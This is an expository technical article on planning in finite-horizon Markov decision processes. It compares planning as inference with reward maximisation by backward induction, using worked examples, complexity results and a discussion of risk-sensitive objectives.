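# Planning as inference and reward maximisation: when optimal planning requires backward induction

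## The planning problem and the two ways to solve it

Planning means choosing what to do now based on what it will lead to later. Control engineers, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence tend to study it with the same model, in which an agent moves through a series of states, each action affects the probabilities of reaching different states next, and some states carry rewards. In the simplest case, the agent knows these probabilities and has a fixed number of steps left.

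Such an agent can choose its actions in two broad ways. It can maximise expected reward, classically by backward induction, which settles the last decision first and works back to the present. Or it can plan by inference, which means supposing that things turn out well, treating this as evidence, and working out which actions probably led there. The two approaches mostly agree when the effects of actions are certain, but differ when those effects depend on chance. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual kinds of inference within one mathematical framework and finds them adequate for planning only where the environment has little randomness.

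### States, actions and rewards

Both approaches start from a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the finite-horizon version, which Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, set out in full, there is a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a number n of steps after which everything stops. If the agent takes action a in state s, it lands in state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to what is missing from that expression: only the current state and action matter, and the earlier history makes no difference. The probability of a whole run of states, given the actions, is therefore a product with one factor per step:

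P(s₁, …, sₙ | s₀, a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Each state s has a reward R(s), which is a number. Some writers attach the reward to the step from one state to the next instead. Da Costa and colleagues point out that one can always include the previous state and action in the description of the current state, so the simpler form is just as general.

The agent's behaviour takes the form of a policy, π: a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state and every time. The return is the total reward from some moment to the end. Since chance has a hand in it, the agent cannot pick its return, only the odds on various returns, and the usual yardstick is the average. The value function gives that average for an agent that is in state s at time t and follows π from then on:

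V(s, t; π) = E[ R(sₜ₊₁) + R(sₜ₊₂) + … + R(sₙ) | sₜ = s, π ]

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In problems that never end, people often give later rewards less weight so that the sum stays finite, but this is unnecessary when n is fixed.

A policy is Bellman-optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state at any time. This is a demanding standard because it also covers states the policy would never reach.

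### Policies and plans

A plan is a sequence of actions, one per step, that stays the same whatever happens along the way. This restriction hardly matters in a world without chance, because the starting state and the plan determine every later state, leaving nothing to react to. When chance affects what happens, the restriction matters a great deal, for earlier actions as well as later ones.

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent can take a safe but longer route, or a short one where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. An agent that considers only plans compares "enter, then left" with "enter, then right", and either may run into the obstacle. An agent that considers policies can also evaluate "enter, then take whichever passage is open". This option may make the short route worth entering when neither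 plan does, so the choice between plans and policies can change the agent's first move.

Engineers call the first kind of control open-loop and the second closed-loop. Todorov's *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing* describes open-loop control as computing the entire sequence of commands in advance, and closed-loop control as computing only the present command, then waiting to see the next state before computing another. One compromise is to make a plan, take its first action, observe the new state and plan again. This improves the later actions but not the first, as Nuijten and de Vries note, because the agent still evaluates the first action as if a fixed sequence of actions will follow it.

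A plan can never do better than the best policy, because every plan is a policy that ignores the state. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026), which deals with agents that cannot see the state directly, calls the gap between the closed-loop and open-loop values the value of information. This gap is zero when nothing the agent could learn would change what it does.

A "policy" can mean a sequence of actions or a rule that chooses each action based on the current state. Below, it means the rule, and a sequence of actions is called a "plan". Active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to bring about the states they prefer, usually uses "policy" for the sequence, and Da Costa and colleagues warn readers about the conflicting definitions. Richard Bellman, the mathematician after whom the optimality standard is named, used both. In the opening pages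 of *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he first defined a policy as a sequence of decisions, then redefined it as a rule that determines each decision from the current state.

### Four ideas from probability

Planning by inference needs a little probability theory. The posterior is the probability of something unknown, x, after one has learned y. Bayes' rule gives it:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

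Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two trains, one of which arrives on time nine times in ten and the other three times in ten. Given that the agent arrived on time, the posterior probability that it took the first train is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. This is a simple case of planning as inference, in which success is the evidence and the action is the unknown. The agent still needs a rule for choosing an action from the posterior. If it samples at random, it will take the worse train a quarter of the time, which it can avoid by always taking the most probable action.

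Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms, a certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin 0.69, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten 0.33.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution q is from another, p:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and its value depends on their order. The divergence from the fair coin to the biased one is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37. If q gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p, the divergence is infinite.

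The last idea is the one that lets reward into a probabilistic model at all. Rewards can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are not probabilities, but exponentiating and rescaling them produces a distribution in which better states are more probable:

p(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βR(s′)) over all states s′

The number β sets how much more probable a state with higher reward is. A state whose reward is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable when β is 1 and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 10. Other functions would also make better states more probable. Todorov explains the choice of the exponential: costs add up over time while probabilities multiply, and the exponential turns sums into products. The reward at each step then becomes a factor in the trajectory's probability.

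Two consequences of this step cause most of the trouble later. One comes from putting the exponentiated rewards into the KL divergence as the preferred distribution p, with q as the distribution of states that the agent predicts:

D(q ‖ p) = −β E[R] − H(q) + log Z

where the average E is now over q. Making the divergence small pushes expected reward up, as one would hope. But it also pushes up the entropy of the predicted states, which has no place in plain reward maximisation. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), the reward part on its own appears as a cross-entropy, −Σ q(s) log p(s), and that part does rank distributions exactly as expected reward does.

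The other consequence is that the order of averaging and exponentiating matters. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, considers an action that gives a reward of 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. Averaging the reward and then exponentiating gives the action a weight of exp(r), while exponentiating first gives r × e + (1 − r). At r = 1/2, these weights are about 1.65 and 1.86. If the reward is 10 instead of 1, they are about 148 and 11,014. An agent that exponentiates first can therefore strongly favour large but unlikely rewards.

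### Maximising reward

The modern form of the first approach comes from Bellman, who observed in 1954 that an agent needs to know only what to do now, given the state it is in, rather than the whole sequence of decisions. The obvious method, he wrote, is to list every possible sequence, compute the return from each and take the best. Even a moderate number of stages makes the list too long, and he thought the method "virtually impossible" when decisions determine only the probabilities of what happens next. In *Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1956) illustrated the saving with a problem that requires two decisions at each of ten stages. Making all the decisions together is a twenty-dimensional problem, which his approach should reduce to two dimensions.

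Bellman's principle of optimality justifies the change. Whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions in an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state. An agent can therefore use backward induction to solve the end of the problem before it knows how it will get there.

The earliest proof by backward induction that Schwalbe and Walker (1997) could find is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. Histories of the method often begin earlier, with the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, and Da Costa and colleagues credit him with developing it, but this appears to be a mistake. Schwalbe and Walker translated his paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to win. He argued that if the win took more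 moves than there are positions, some position would come up twice, and the player could have done the first time what worked the second time.

### Inferring actions

Todorov illustrates the second approach with someone who wants to be holding a coffee cup one second from now. If we imagine that the second has passed and the fingers are already around the cup, choosing which muscles to activate becomes a matter of inferring what muscle activity brought the hand from its starting position to the cup. This treats the goal as a sensory measurement, although nobody has made one.

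In 1960 Rudolf Kalman discovered that estimation and control lead to the same equations in systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. A common starting point for planning as inference is *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003). Attias treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, and computed their posterior given that the agent reaches its goal within a given number of steps.

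Three years later Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that the action sequence this calculation produces does not maximise expected reward. They treated the policy as the unknown instead. They turned reward into a yes-or-no observation, with the probability of "yes" proportional to the reward, and proved that the overall probability of "yes" is then proportional to the expected discounted return. The policy that makes "yes" most probable therefore also maximises that return. To find it they used expectation maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm, which here alternates between inferring what happens on runs that produce a "yes" and using the result to improve the policy.

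So almost from the start the label covered methods that give different answers. Toussaint and Storkey made the probability of success proportional to reward. Much of the later literature, including the work reviewed in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), instead uses optimality variables, which are invented observations whose probability grows exponentially with reward. Active inference uses its own objective, expected free energy, and Tolpin puts a distribution directly over policies, without invented observations. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found no consistency in what researchers mean by "planning as inference". The safest definition is loose and covers any method that gets its actions by computing or approximating a probability distribution in a model that encodes which outcomes are good.

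### SAFE, BRANCH and GAMBLE

A small problem is enough to compare these methods. The agent makes two decisions and receives a reward only at the end. It first chooses between SAFE, BRANCH and GAMBLE, then between l and r. The second choice is available after every first choice but affects the outcome only after BRANCH. The four final states are named after their rewards: 0, 6, 10 and 20.

| First action | State at the second decision | Second action | Final reward |
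|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | S, for certain | l or r | 6 |
| BRANCH | L, with probability 1/2 | l | 10 |
| | | r | 0 |
| | R, with probability 1/2 | l | 0 |
| | | r | 10 |
| GAMBLE | G, for certain | l or r | 20 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 |

SAFE involves no chance. After BRANCH, the result is randomly L or R, but the agent sees which it is before acting again and can choose its second action to match. After GAMBLE, the outcome is also random, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change it.

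There are six plans, one for each pair of a first and a second action. There are 48 deterministic policies, because a policy chooses one of three first actions and then l or r for each of the four states in the middle. Most of these policies differ only in choices that don't affect the outcome. However, the policy "BRANCH, then l in L and r in R" differs in a way that matters, and none of the six plans can express it.

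The methods do not agree on the first action. Each of the three is the choice of at least one of them.

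## Backward induction and the sense in which it is required

Backward induction fills in a table with one entry for each state at each time. The entry V\*(s, t) is the highest expected reward that an agent in state s at time t can still collect. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so V\*(s, n) = 0 for every state. Each earlier entry depends only on the entries one step later. For every action a, the agent computes

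Q(s, a, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + V\*(s′, t + 1) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the expected reward from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent then records the largest of these numbers, along with an action that attains it:

V\*(s, t) = the maximum of Q(s, a, t) over all actions a

It does this for every state at time n − 1, then for every state at time n − 2, and so on back to time 0.

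The example with SAFE, BRANCH and GAMBLE has two decisions, so the agent begins with the second. In S, both l and r yield 6. In L, l yields 10 and r yields 0, so the agent records l and the value 10. In R it records r, also with the value 10. In G, both actions yield 0.1 × 20, or 2. The first decision is then a short piece of arithmetic:

- SAFE: 6
- BRANCH: ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10
- GAMBLE: 2

The agent should choose BRANCH. This result depends on picking the better of l and r separately in L and in R before averaging over the two states. An agent that compares plans must average first, so it values BRANCH at only 5 and prefers SAFE.

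### The characterisation theorem

Da Costa and colleagues prove that this procedure always produces a Bellman-optimal policy, and that every Bellman-optimal policy satisfies the same backward relation. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward, which is the one the procedure picks. Now suppose the procedure produces a Bellman-optimal policy for every problem with n − 1 steps, and consider any other policy in a problem with n steps. By assumption, this other policy cannot do better than backward induction from time 1 onwards in any state, so replacing its later choices with those from backward induction never lowers the value of a first action. Backward induction picks the best first action given those later choices, so the other policy cannot do better from time 0 either.

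For the converse, suppose that a Bellman-optimal policy sometimes takes an action in state s at time t that does not maximise expected reward. Changing the policy only at that point, so that it takes a maximising action, raises its value in state s at time t. This contradicts the assumption that it was optimal.

The argument uses two properties of expected total reward. The total splits into the next reward plus the rest, and raising the value of a later state never makes an earlier action worse. Backward induction can fail for objectives that lack these properties.

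The theorem as printed needs a correction. It requires a policy to give an action positive probability if and only if that action is a maximiser, so the policy would have to use every action tied for best. In the example, l and r tie in both S and G, so four of the 48 deterministic policies are Bellman-optimal, but none satisfies the printed relation. The proof in the appendix supports only the weaker claim that every action the policy uses must be a maximiser. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that holds when actions tie, in which a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses an action that maximises the right-hand side of the recurrence.

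The separate proof that a Bellman-optimal policy exists also has a gap. It uses Zorn's lemma, a general result about ordered sets, to find a policy that no other policy beats. But two policies can each be better in different states, so an unbeaten policy need not be the best in every state. The result still holds, because backward induction constructs a policy that is best in every state.

Da Costa and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an agent that maximises reward "must plan like backward induction". If this means that the agent's choices must match those of backward induction, up to ties, it restates the theorem and is correct for an agent that has to be optimal in every state. It does not follow that every agent that earns the highest expected reward must match backward induction in this way, or that an agent has to calculate from the end to the beginning.

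Their illustration shows reasoning back from a goal in a world without chance, which is different from backward induction. Someone wants to be at the grocery store, works out that this requires driving there, and then that driving requires putting on shoes. This reasoning produces a plan, whereas backward induction doesn't require a goal and determines what to do in every state, including those the agent would rather avoid.

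### States the agent never reaches

Most agents start somewhere in particular. If all that matters is the expected reward from that starting state s₀, a policy can fall short of Bellman-optimality and lose nothing. One can write down exactly what a policy π loses:

V\*(s₀, 0) − V(s₀, 0; π) = Σ Pr(sₜ = s | π) × π(a | s, t) × [ V\*(s, t) − Q(s, a, t) ]

The sum runs over all times, states and actions. The term in square brackets is the shortfall of action a, which is how much worse it is than the best action in that state when optimal choices follow. The formula comes from comparing an agent that follows π for t steps and then acts optimally with one that follows π for one more step before acting optimally. The second agent loses the shortfall of the action π takes at time t, averaged over the states it might be in. Adding these losses from the first step to the last gives the total loss.

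The policy that chooses BRANCH and then l whatever happens makes a mistake only in R, where l has a shortfall of 10. It reaches R half the time, so it loses an average of 5 of the possible 10.

No term in the sum is negative, so the loss is zero only if every term is zero. A policy therefore earns the maximum from its starting state exactly when it uses only maximising actions in every state it reaches with positive probability. Its actions in other states do not affect the loss. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) uses this fact to treat policies that differ only in states they cannot reach as the same, by assigning a fixed default action in those states.

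Raising the reward for SAFE from 6 to 12 makes SAFE the best first action, so the agent never reaches L, R or G. Its policy could choose r in L and l in R, which would earn nothing in either state, and the agent would still collect 12. Sixteen deterministic policies earn the maximum from the start, one for each way of choosing l or r in the four middle states, but only four of them are Bellman-optimal.

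The agent also has less to work out. No reward after BRANCH exceeds 10, so the agent can reject BRANCH without deciding what it would do in L or R. To reject an action, an agent needs only an upper limit on the action's value, which can be much easier to find than the exact value.

Game theorists make a similar distinction. In an equilibrium, no player would want to switch strategy after learning the others' strategies. Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium subgame perfect if the strategies also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a game in its own right, including parts the players never reach. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out, which matters because a threat can change an opponent's behaviour even if nobody has to carry it out. A single agent in an MDP has no opponent to influence, so a bad choice in a state it never reaches does not reduce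 its reward.

*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) adapts the idea to a single decision-maker. In its example, someone turns down scones, intending to choose ice cream over cake later. The intention passes the paper's test if the person would also choose ice cream when offered only ice cream or cake. A strategy in the paper doesn't specify choices that its earlier decisions rule out, so passing the test is closer to earning the maximum from the start than to Bellman-optimality.

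The stronger property, Bellman optimality, is still useful because an agent may reach a state it thought impossible if it executes an action incorrectly or its transition probabilities are slightly wrong. A Bellman-optimal policy already specifies a good action for that state. This matters less if the agent can stop and replan.

### Other ways to compute the policy

Backward induction does one small calculation for every combination of step, state, action and next state, so its cost is proportional to n × (number of states)² × (number of actions). Often an action leads to only a few possible next states. The cost is then proportional to the number of steps times the number of transitions with non-zero probability, as Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)*, notes. Several other methods reach the same policy or come close to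 it. Here is the size of the job for each in a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, where any action can lead to any state:

| Method | Size of the job |
|---|---|
| Listing every deterministic policy | about 10³⁰ policies |
| Backward induction | 2,000 products of a probability and a value |
| Linear programming | 200 unknowns and 100 equations |
| Forward search, without merging repeated states | about 10¹³ paths |
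| Sparse sampling, with 5 samples per action | 10¹⁰ sampled paths |
| Policy search | 200 adjustable numbers, updated many times |

**Linear programming** deals with all the steps at once. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the state-action frequencies xₜ(s, a), each of which is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t and takes action a. Mifrani and Noll work with several kinds of reward at once, and ordinary MDPs are the special case with one. The frequencies must not be negative, the ones at time 0 must match the starting state, and the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

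Σ xₜ₊₁(s′, a) over actions a = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × xₜ(s, a) over states s and actions a

Any frequencies that satisfy these conditions come from some policy, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. For the running example, the program is to maximise

6 x(SAFE) + 2 x(GAMBLE) + 10 x(L, l) + 10 x(R, r)

where the three first actions have frequencies that sum to 1, x(L, l) + x(L, r) = ½ x(BRANCH), and x(R, l) + x(R, r) = ½ x(BRANCH). Since x(L, l) and x(R, r) can each be at most half of x(BRANCH), the total can't exceed 6 x(SAFE) + 10 x(BRANCH) + 2 x(GAMBLE). The best solution puts everything on BRANCH and earns 10. To recover the policy, one divides each frequency by the total for its state. In a state that the agent never reaches this gives zero divided by zero, so the program leaves the choice there open.

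Nothing in this requires starting from the end, but the backward relation is not far away. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, write out both programs for problems that never end. With a fixed number of steps, the unknowns in the dual are numbers U(s, t), and the aim is to make U(s₀, 0) as small as possible while satisfying, for every action,

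U(s, t) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + U(s′, t + 1) ]

with U(s, n) = 0. This is the backward recursion with "at least" in place of the maximum. An optimal solution uses an action only if its inequality holds with equality, which is the condition from the theorem again, restricted to states the agent reaches. Elsewhere U only has to be high enough to count as an upper limit. If SAFE pays 12, for instance, U can be 10 in both L and R, or 12 in both.

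A general-purpose solver is an expensive way to get there. By Tseng's count, the best guarantee for linear programming in 1990 grew with a higher power of the horizon, against simple proportionality for backward induction. The attraction is flexibility. Someone who wants to limit the probability of entering a certain state, or the average use of some resource, can add another inequality. (One kind of planning as inference also turns into this linear program in the limit.)

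**Policy iteration** starts from any policy, computes its value in every state, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. It updates all the steps together, but with a fixed horizon the backward order still emerges. Suppose the initial policy in the example is SAFE, followed by l in every state. Under this policy L is worth 10 and R is worth 0, so BRANCH is worth 5. The first round therefore keeps SAFE but changes l to r in R. In the second round R is worth 10, so BRANCH is worth 10 and the first action changes to BRANCH. In general, the last decision is optimal after at most one round, the last two after at most two, and so on.

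Forward search begins at the current state and follows every action to every possible next state until the steps run out. It can ignore states that the agent cannot reach, which greatly reduces computation when there are many of them. If it also merges repeated visits to the same state at the same time, the tree is never wider than the number of reachable states. The agent explores forwards, but it still can't assign a value to a state until it has values for the states that follow.

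When there are too many possible next states to list, the agent can sample them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. For each of k actions, their algorithm draws C next states, does the same from each of those, and continues to a depth of H. It then works back from the leaves, using sample averages in place of the true expectations. They proved that this gives a near-optimal action, and that neither C nor H needs to grow with the number of states. However, the running time is proportional to (kC)ᴴ. Their main result is for discounted rewards, but they note that it extends to a fixed horizon.

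Sampling also biases the value estimates upward. With five samples per action, the estimated value of GAMBLE in the running example is 3.3 on average, although the true value is 2. This happens because the two actions in G are equally good, but their sample averages differ by chance, and the algorithm keeps the higher one. Taking more samples reduces the bias.

Any algorithm that has only the simulator can need exponentially many calls, as theirs does. Kearns and colleagues show this with a tree in which every state has two actions, each leading to a different next state, and a reward is hidden at one random leaf. Finding the reward takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls. The tree has about that many states, so backward induction would take no less computation.

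**Policy search** directly adjusts the probabilities in a policy to increase expected reward. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Klein, Weissmann and Döring (2023) compared two gradient ascent methods that use a separate parameter for every time, state and action. One trains the policy for all time steps simultaneously. The other trains it for the last time step until it is nearly optimal there, then for the one before, and so on. Both converge to an optimal policy, but the bound on the number of gradient steps involves H⁵ for simultaneous training and H³ for backward training, where H is the horizon.

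The running example shows where the extra work comes from. At first the agent chooses between l and r at random, so BRANCH is worth 5, compared with 6 for SAFE. Simultaneous training therefore shifts the first decision towards SAFE until the agent chooses the matching second action more than 60% of the time. As the agent tries BRANCH less often, it also gets less practice in L and R.

An upper bound doesn't prove that simultaneous training has to be slower, although Klein and colleagues also found that the backward version did better in a five-step toy problem. The evidence is stronger for problems that never end. Klein, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Structure Matters* that the computation a backward version needs for these problems grows only polynomially with the effective horizon, while other researchers had already found examples in which ordinary policy gradient takes exponentially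 long.

So an agent can maximise reward without backward induction, but this usually takes more computation unless many states are unreachable or an approximate answer is enough.

### Whether the chain of steps can be shortened

Within one step of backward induction, different processors can work on different states at the same time, but the steps must run in order because each uses the values computed in the previous one. This alone does not rule out another method that, with enough processors, could solve a thousand-step problem in only a few rounds of work.

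Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, gave strong evidence that this is impossible in general by proving that finding an optimal policy is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input, and a P-complete problem is one into which every other problem in P can be translated efficiently. A highly parallel algorithm for MDPs would therefore imply one for every problem in P, which most researchers consider unlikely but nobody had ruled out. Linear programming does not avoid this obstacle, because, as Littman and colleagues point out, it is P-complete too. An inference method that always returned the optimal policy would not avoid it either, since the result applies to the problem however it is solved.

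Without chance the picture changes completely. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that deterministic problems can be solved very fast in parallel. A doubling trick makes it clear why. Let Mₖ(s, s″) be the highest reward for getting from s to s″ in exactly k steps. Then

M₂ₖ(s, s″) = the maximum of Mₖ(s, s′) + Mₖ(s′, s″) over all midpoints s′

Ten rounds of this doubling cover 1,024 steps, and the halves of a route can be worked out at the same time. Doubling also works when there is chance but no choice, because repeatedly squaring the table of transition probabilities gives the probabilities for two steps, then four, then eight. It fails when chance and choice alternate. The agent can then choose only the probabilities of reaching each midpoint, and the best choice depends on the value of each midpoint, which depends on everything that comes later.

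The result of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis assumes that the number of steps is not enormous compared with the rest of the problem. If the same transition probabilities apply at every step, the horizon can instead be given as a single number. A horizon of one million takes only seven digits to write, but backward induction needs a million rounds, so its running time is exponential in the length of the input. Whether a better method existed remained open for three decades, until Balaji and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no method can always find the optimal first action in time polynomial in the length of the input. This conclusion does not rely on any unproved assumption.

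The proof by Balaji and colleagues uses backward induction to run programs. For example, a program might repeatedly replace x with the larger of x + y and y + y. An MDP can imitate it with one state for x and one for y. In the x state, one action leads to either state with probability ½, and the other always leads to the y state. Taking the expected value performs the addition, apart from a factor of ½, and choosing the better action takes the maximum. Each round of backward induction then carries out one replacement. Balaji and colleagues showed that programs built from such commands can simulate any computation that takes exponential time, so a general way to skip rounds would also speed up all those computations.

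Shortcuts exist for special cases. When later rewards count for less, the best action far from the end often stops depending on how many steps remain. Tseng's algorithm runs backward induction until it finds this settled policy. Because the policy is then fixed, the algorithm can evaluate it over the remaining steps by repeatedly doubling the number of steps covered. If the discount factor is fixed and the infinite-horizon problem has only one optimal policy, the running time grows with the logarithm of the horizon. If there are several optimal policies, the optimal action can keep switching as the horizon gets longer, and the algorithm guarantees only a value within a chosen distance of the best.

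## Objectives for which backward induction fails

Backward induction settles a later decision without asking what the agent has already earned, or what would have happened if chance had gone the other way. This is safe for an agent that maximises expected total reward, because of four features of its problem:

- Rewards add up, so whatever the agent has already collected raises the score of every remaining option by the same amount.
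- The agent averages over chance, so an improvement in one branch counts the same whatever the other branches contain.
- The state includes everything about the past that matters for the future, and the agent can see it.
- The agent's preferences do not change with time.

Without any one of these, backward induction can go wrong, though there is often a repair.

### A target for the total

Suppose an agent's only goal is a total reward of at least 2. A coin toss gives it a reward of 0 or 1, and both outcomes lead to the same state. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0.

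If the coin gave a reward of 1, the sure 1 always reaches the target and the gamble reaches it half the time. If the coin gave 0, the sure 1 always falls short and the gamble again succeeds half the time. The agent should therefore take the sure 1 after a 1 and gamble after a 0, which succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, and succeeds with probability 0.5 whether it takes the sure 1, gambles or randomises between them.

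The transitions are Markov, since the coin doesn't affect the gamble's reward. The state leaves out the running total because an agent that maximises expected reward doesn't need it. Such an agent would be indifferent between the policies, as each has an expected total of 1.5. Adding the total to the state fixes the problem. The middle state splits into "0 so far" and "1 so far", and the agent gets a single reward at the end, 1 if it reached the target and 0 if it didn't. The probability of success is now an expected reward, so backward induction finds the policy that succeeds with probability 0.75.

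In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) trace this approach to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 for conditional value at risk, the average over a given worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. They note that the resulting algorithms are much more computationally demanding in practice. The table needs an entry for every total reward the agent might have accumulated. If the reward at each step is a whole number from 0 to 10, there are at most 10n + 1 totals after n steps. But if the reward at step t is either 0 or 2ᵗ, every sequence of rewards gives a different total, so the number of totals doubles with each step.

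### A penalty for variance

Backward induction can fail even when the agent remembers the past. Suppose an agent scores a policy by the mean of its total reward minus three times the variance. The agent tosses a coin. Heads ends the problem with a reward of 4, and tails lets the agent choose between a sure 4 and a sure 5.

An agent that commits in advance to taking 4 after tails gets 4 however the coin lands, so its score is 4. If it takes 5 after tails instead, the mean rises to 4.5, but the variance rises to 0.25, and the score falls to 4.5 − 0.75 = 3.75. An agent using backward induction still takes the 5, because once the coin has landed tails there is no variance left and 5 beats 4. Adding the running total to the state doesn't help, because the agent has earned nothing yet and already knows everything that has happened, while the best choice depends on the 4 it would have received after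 heads.

This objective is odd because it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones, and here the agent gives up a sure gain to avoid a good surprise. But the conflict also arises for objectives without this flaw. Suppose that the agent maximises the average over the worst half of its outcomes, that heads pays 10, and that tails offers a sure 5 or an even chance of 4 or 20. After tails, the agent prefers the sure 5, which scores 5, to the gamble, which scores 4. Before the toss, it prefers the plan to gamble after tails, which scores 7, to the plan to take the sure 5, which scores 5. The plan to gamble scores 7 because the worst half of its outcomes consists equally of the 4 and the 10 from heads.

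For the variance penalty there is a neat way to find the best commitment. The variance of the total Z is the smallest value of E[(Z − m)²] over all fixed numbers m, so

mean − 3 × variance = the maximum of E[ Z − 3(Z − m)² ] over all m

For any given m, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected reward at the end, so the agent can run backward induction once for each m and keep the best result. With m = 4.5, taking 4 after tails is worth 3.25 and taking 5 is worth 4.25, so the agent takes 5 and its overall score is 3.75. With m = 4, taking 4 is worth 4 and taking 5 is worth 2, so the agent takes 4 and its overall score is 4. No other m gives a higher score.

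*Yet another distributional Bellman equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2026) describes a way to make backward induction work for almost any objective. The method replaces the state with the probability distribution over states and running totals that the agent could calculate before the start. An action in this new problem is a rule for one step that gives action probabilities for every combination of state and total. The current distribution and the rule together determine the next distribution, so the new problem is deterministic. The paper proves that backward induction on this problem finds an optimal policy whenever the objective is a continuous function of the final distribution (a slightly weaker condition is enough).

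In the coin example, the lifted calculation evaluates heads and tails together and produces the rule "take 4 after tails". But lifting gives even a tiny problem infinitely many states. The agent must also commit to the rule, because if it solves the problem again after seeing tails, it starts from a distribution in which heads has probability zero and takes the 5.

### The objectives that survive

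Marthe and colleagues asked which objectives backward induction can optimise without modification. They considered a version that keeps the full distribution of the reward still to come for each state and time. In every state, it picks the action whose distribution scores highest under the objective, then passes that distribution back one step. If this version fails for some objective, a version that keeps less information can't succeed.

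They proved that it works in every finite-horizon MDP without discounting only if the objective is the expected total reward or an exponential utility,

U = (1/λ) log E[ exp(λZ) ]

or something that ranks distributions in the same way. Here λ is the risk parameter. The agent seeks risk if it is positive and avoids risk if it is negative, and as λ approaches zero, U approaches the mean. (Strictly, one should also allow for agents that minimise these quantities or are indifferent to everything.) The theorem assumes that the objective is continuous, meaning that the score changes only slightly when one moves probability a short distance on average. This assumption matters. An agent that maximises the mean and uses variance only to break ties can work backwards too, but no single score represents its preferences.

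The proof requires an objective to have two properties, and each example above lacks one of them. **Independence** means that if one distribution beats another, it still does after the agent mixes both with the same third distribution. The variance penalty violates independence, because 5 beats 4 in isolation but loses once both are mixed with the 4 from heads. **Translation** means that adding the same amount to every outcome never reverses a preference. The target violates translation, because adding 1 turns the sure 1 from a certain failure into a certain success.

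By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous objective with the independence property must rank distributions by the expectation of some function f of the total. Translation then determines the shape of f. Take an even chance of 0 or h, and let φ(h) be the sure amount that the agent finds equally good. Adding x to everything must leave the two equally good, so

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

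Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h to zero gives f″(x) = c f′(x), where c is a constant. So f is a straight line if c is zero and an exponential otherwise.

The exponential survives because it turns sums into products, which is also why planning by inference uses it. If the agent has already earned r, then E[exp(λ(r + Z))] = exp(λr) × E[exp(λZ)], and the factor exp(λr) is the same for every option. With λ = 1, for instance, an even chance of 2 or 0 is worth 1.43, so the agent prefers it to a sure 1. After the agent has earned 1, the two are worth 2.43 and 2, and the gap is unchanged. The recursion is

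Q(s, a, t) = (1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp( λ[ R(s′) + V\*(s′, t + 1) ] )

with V\* as the maximum over actions, as before.

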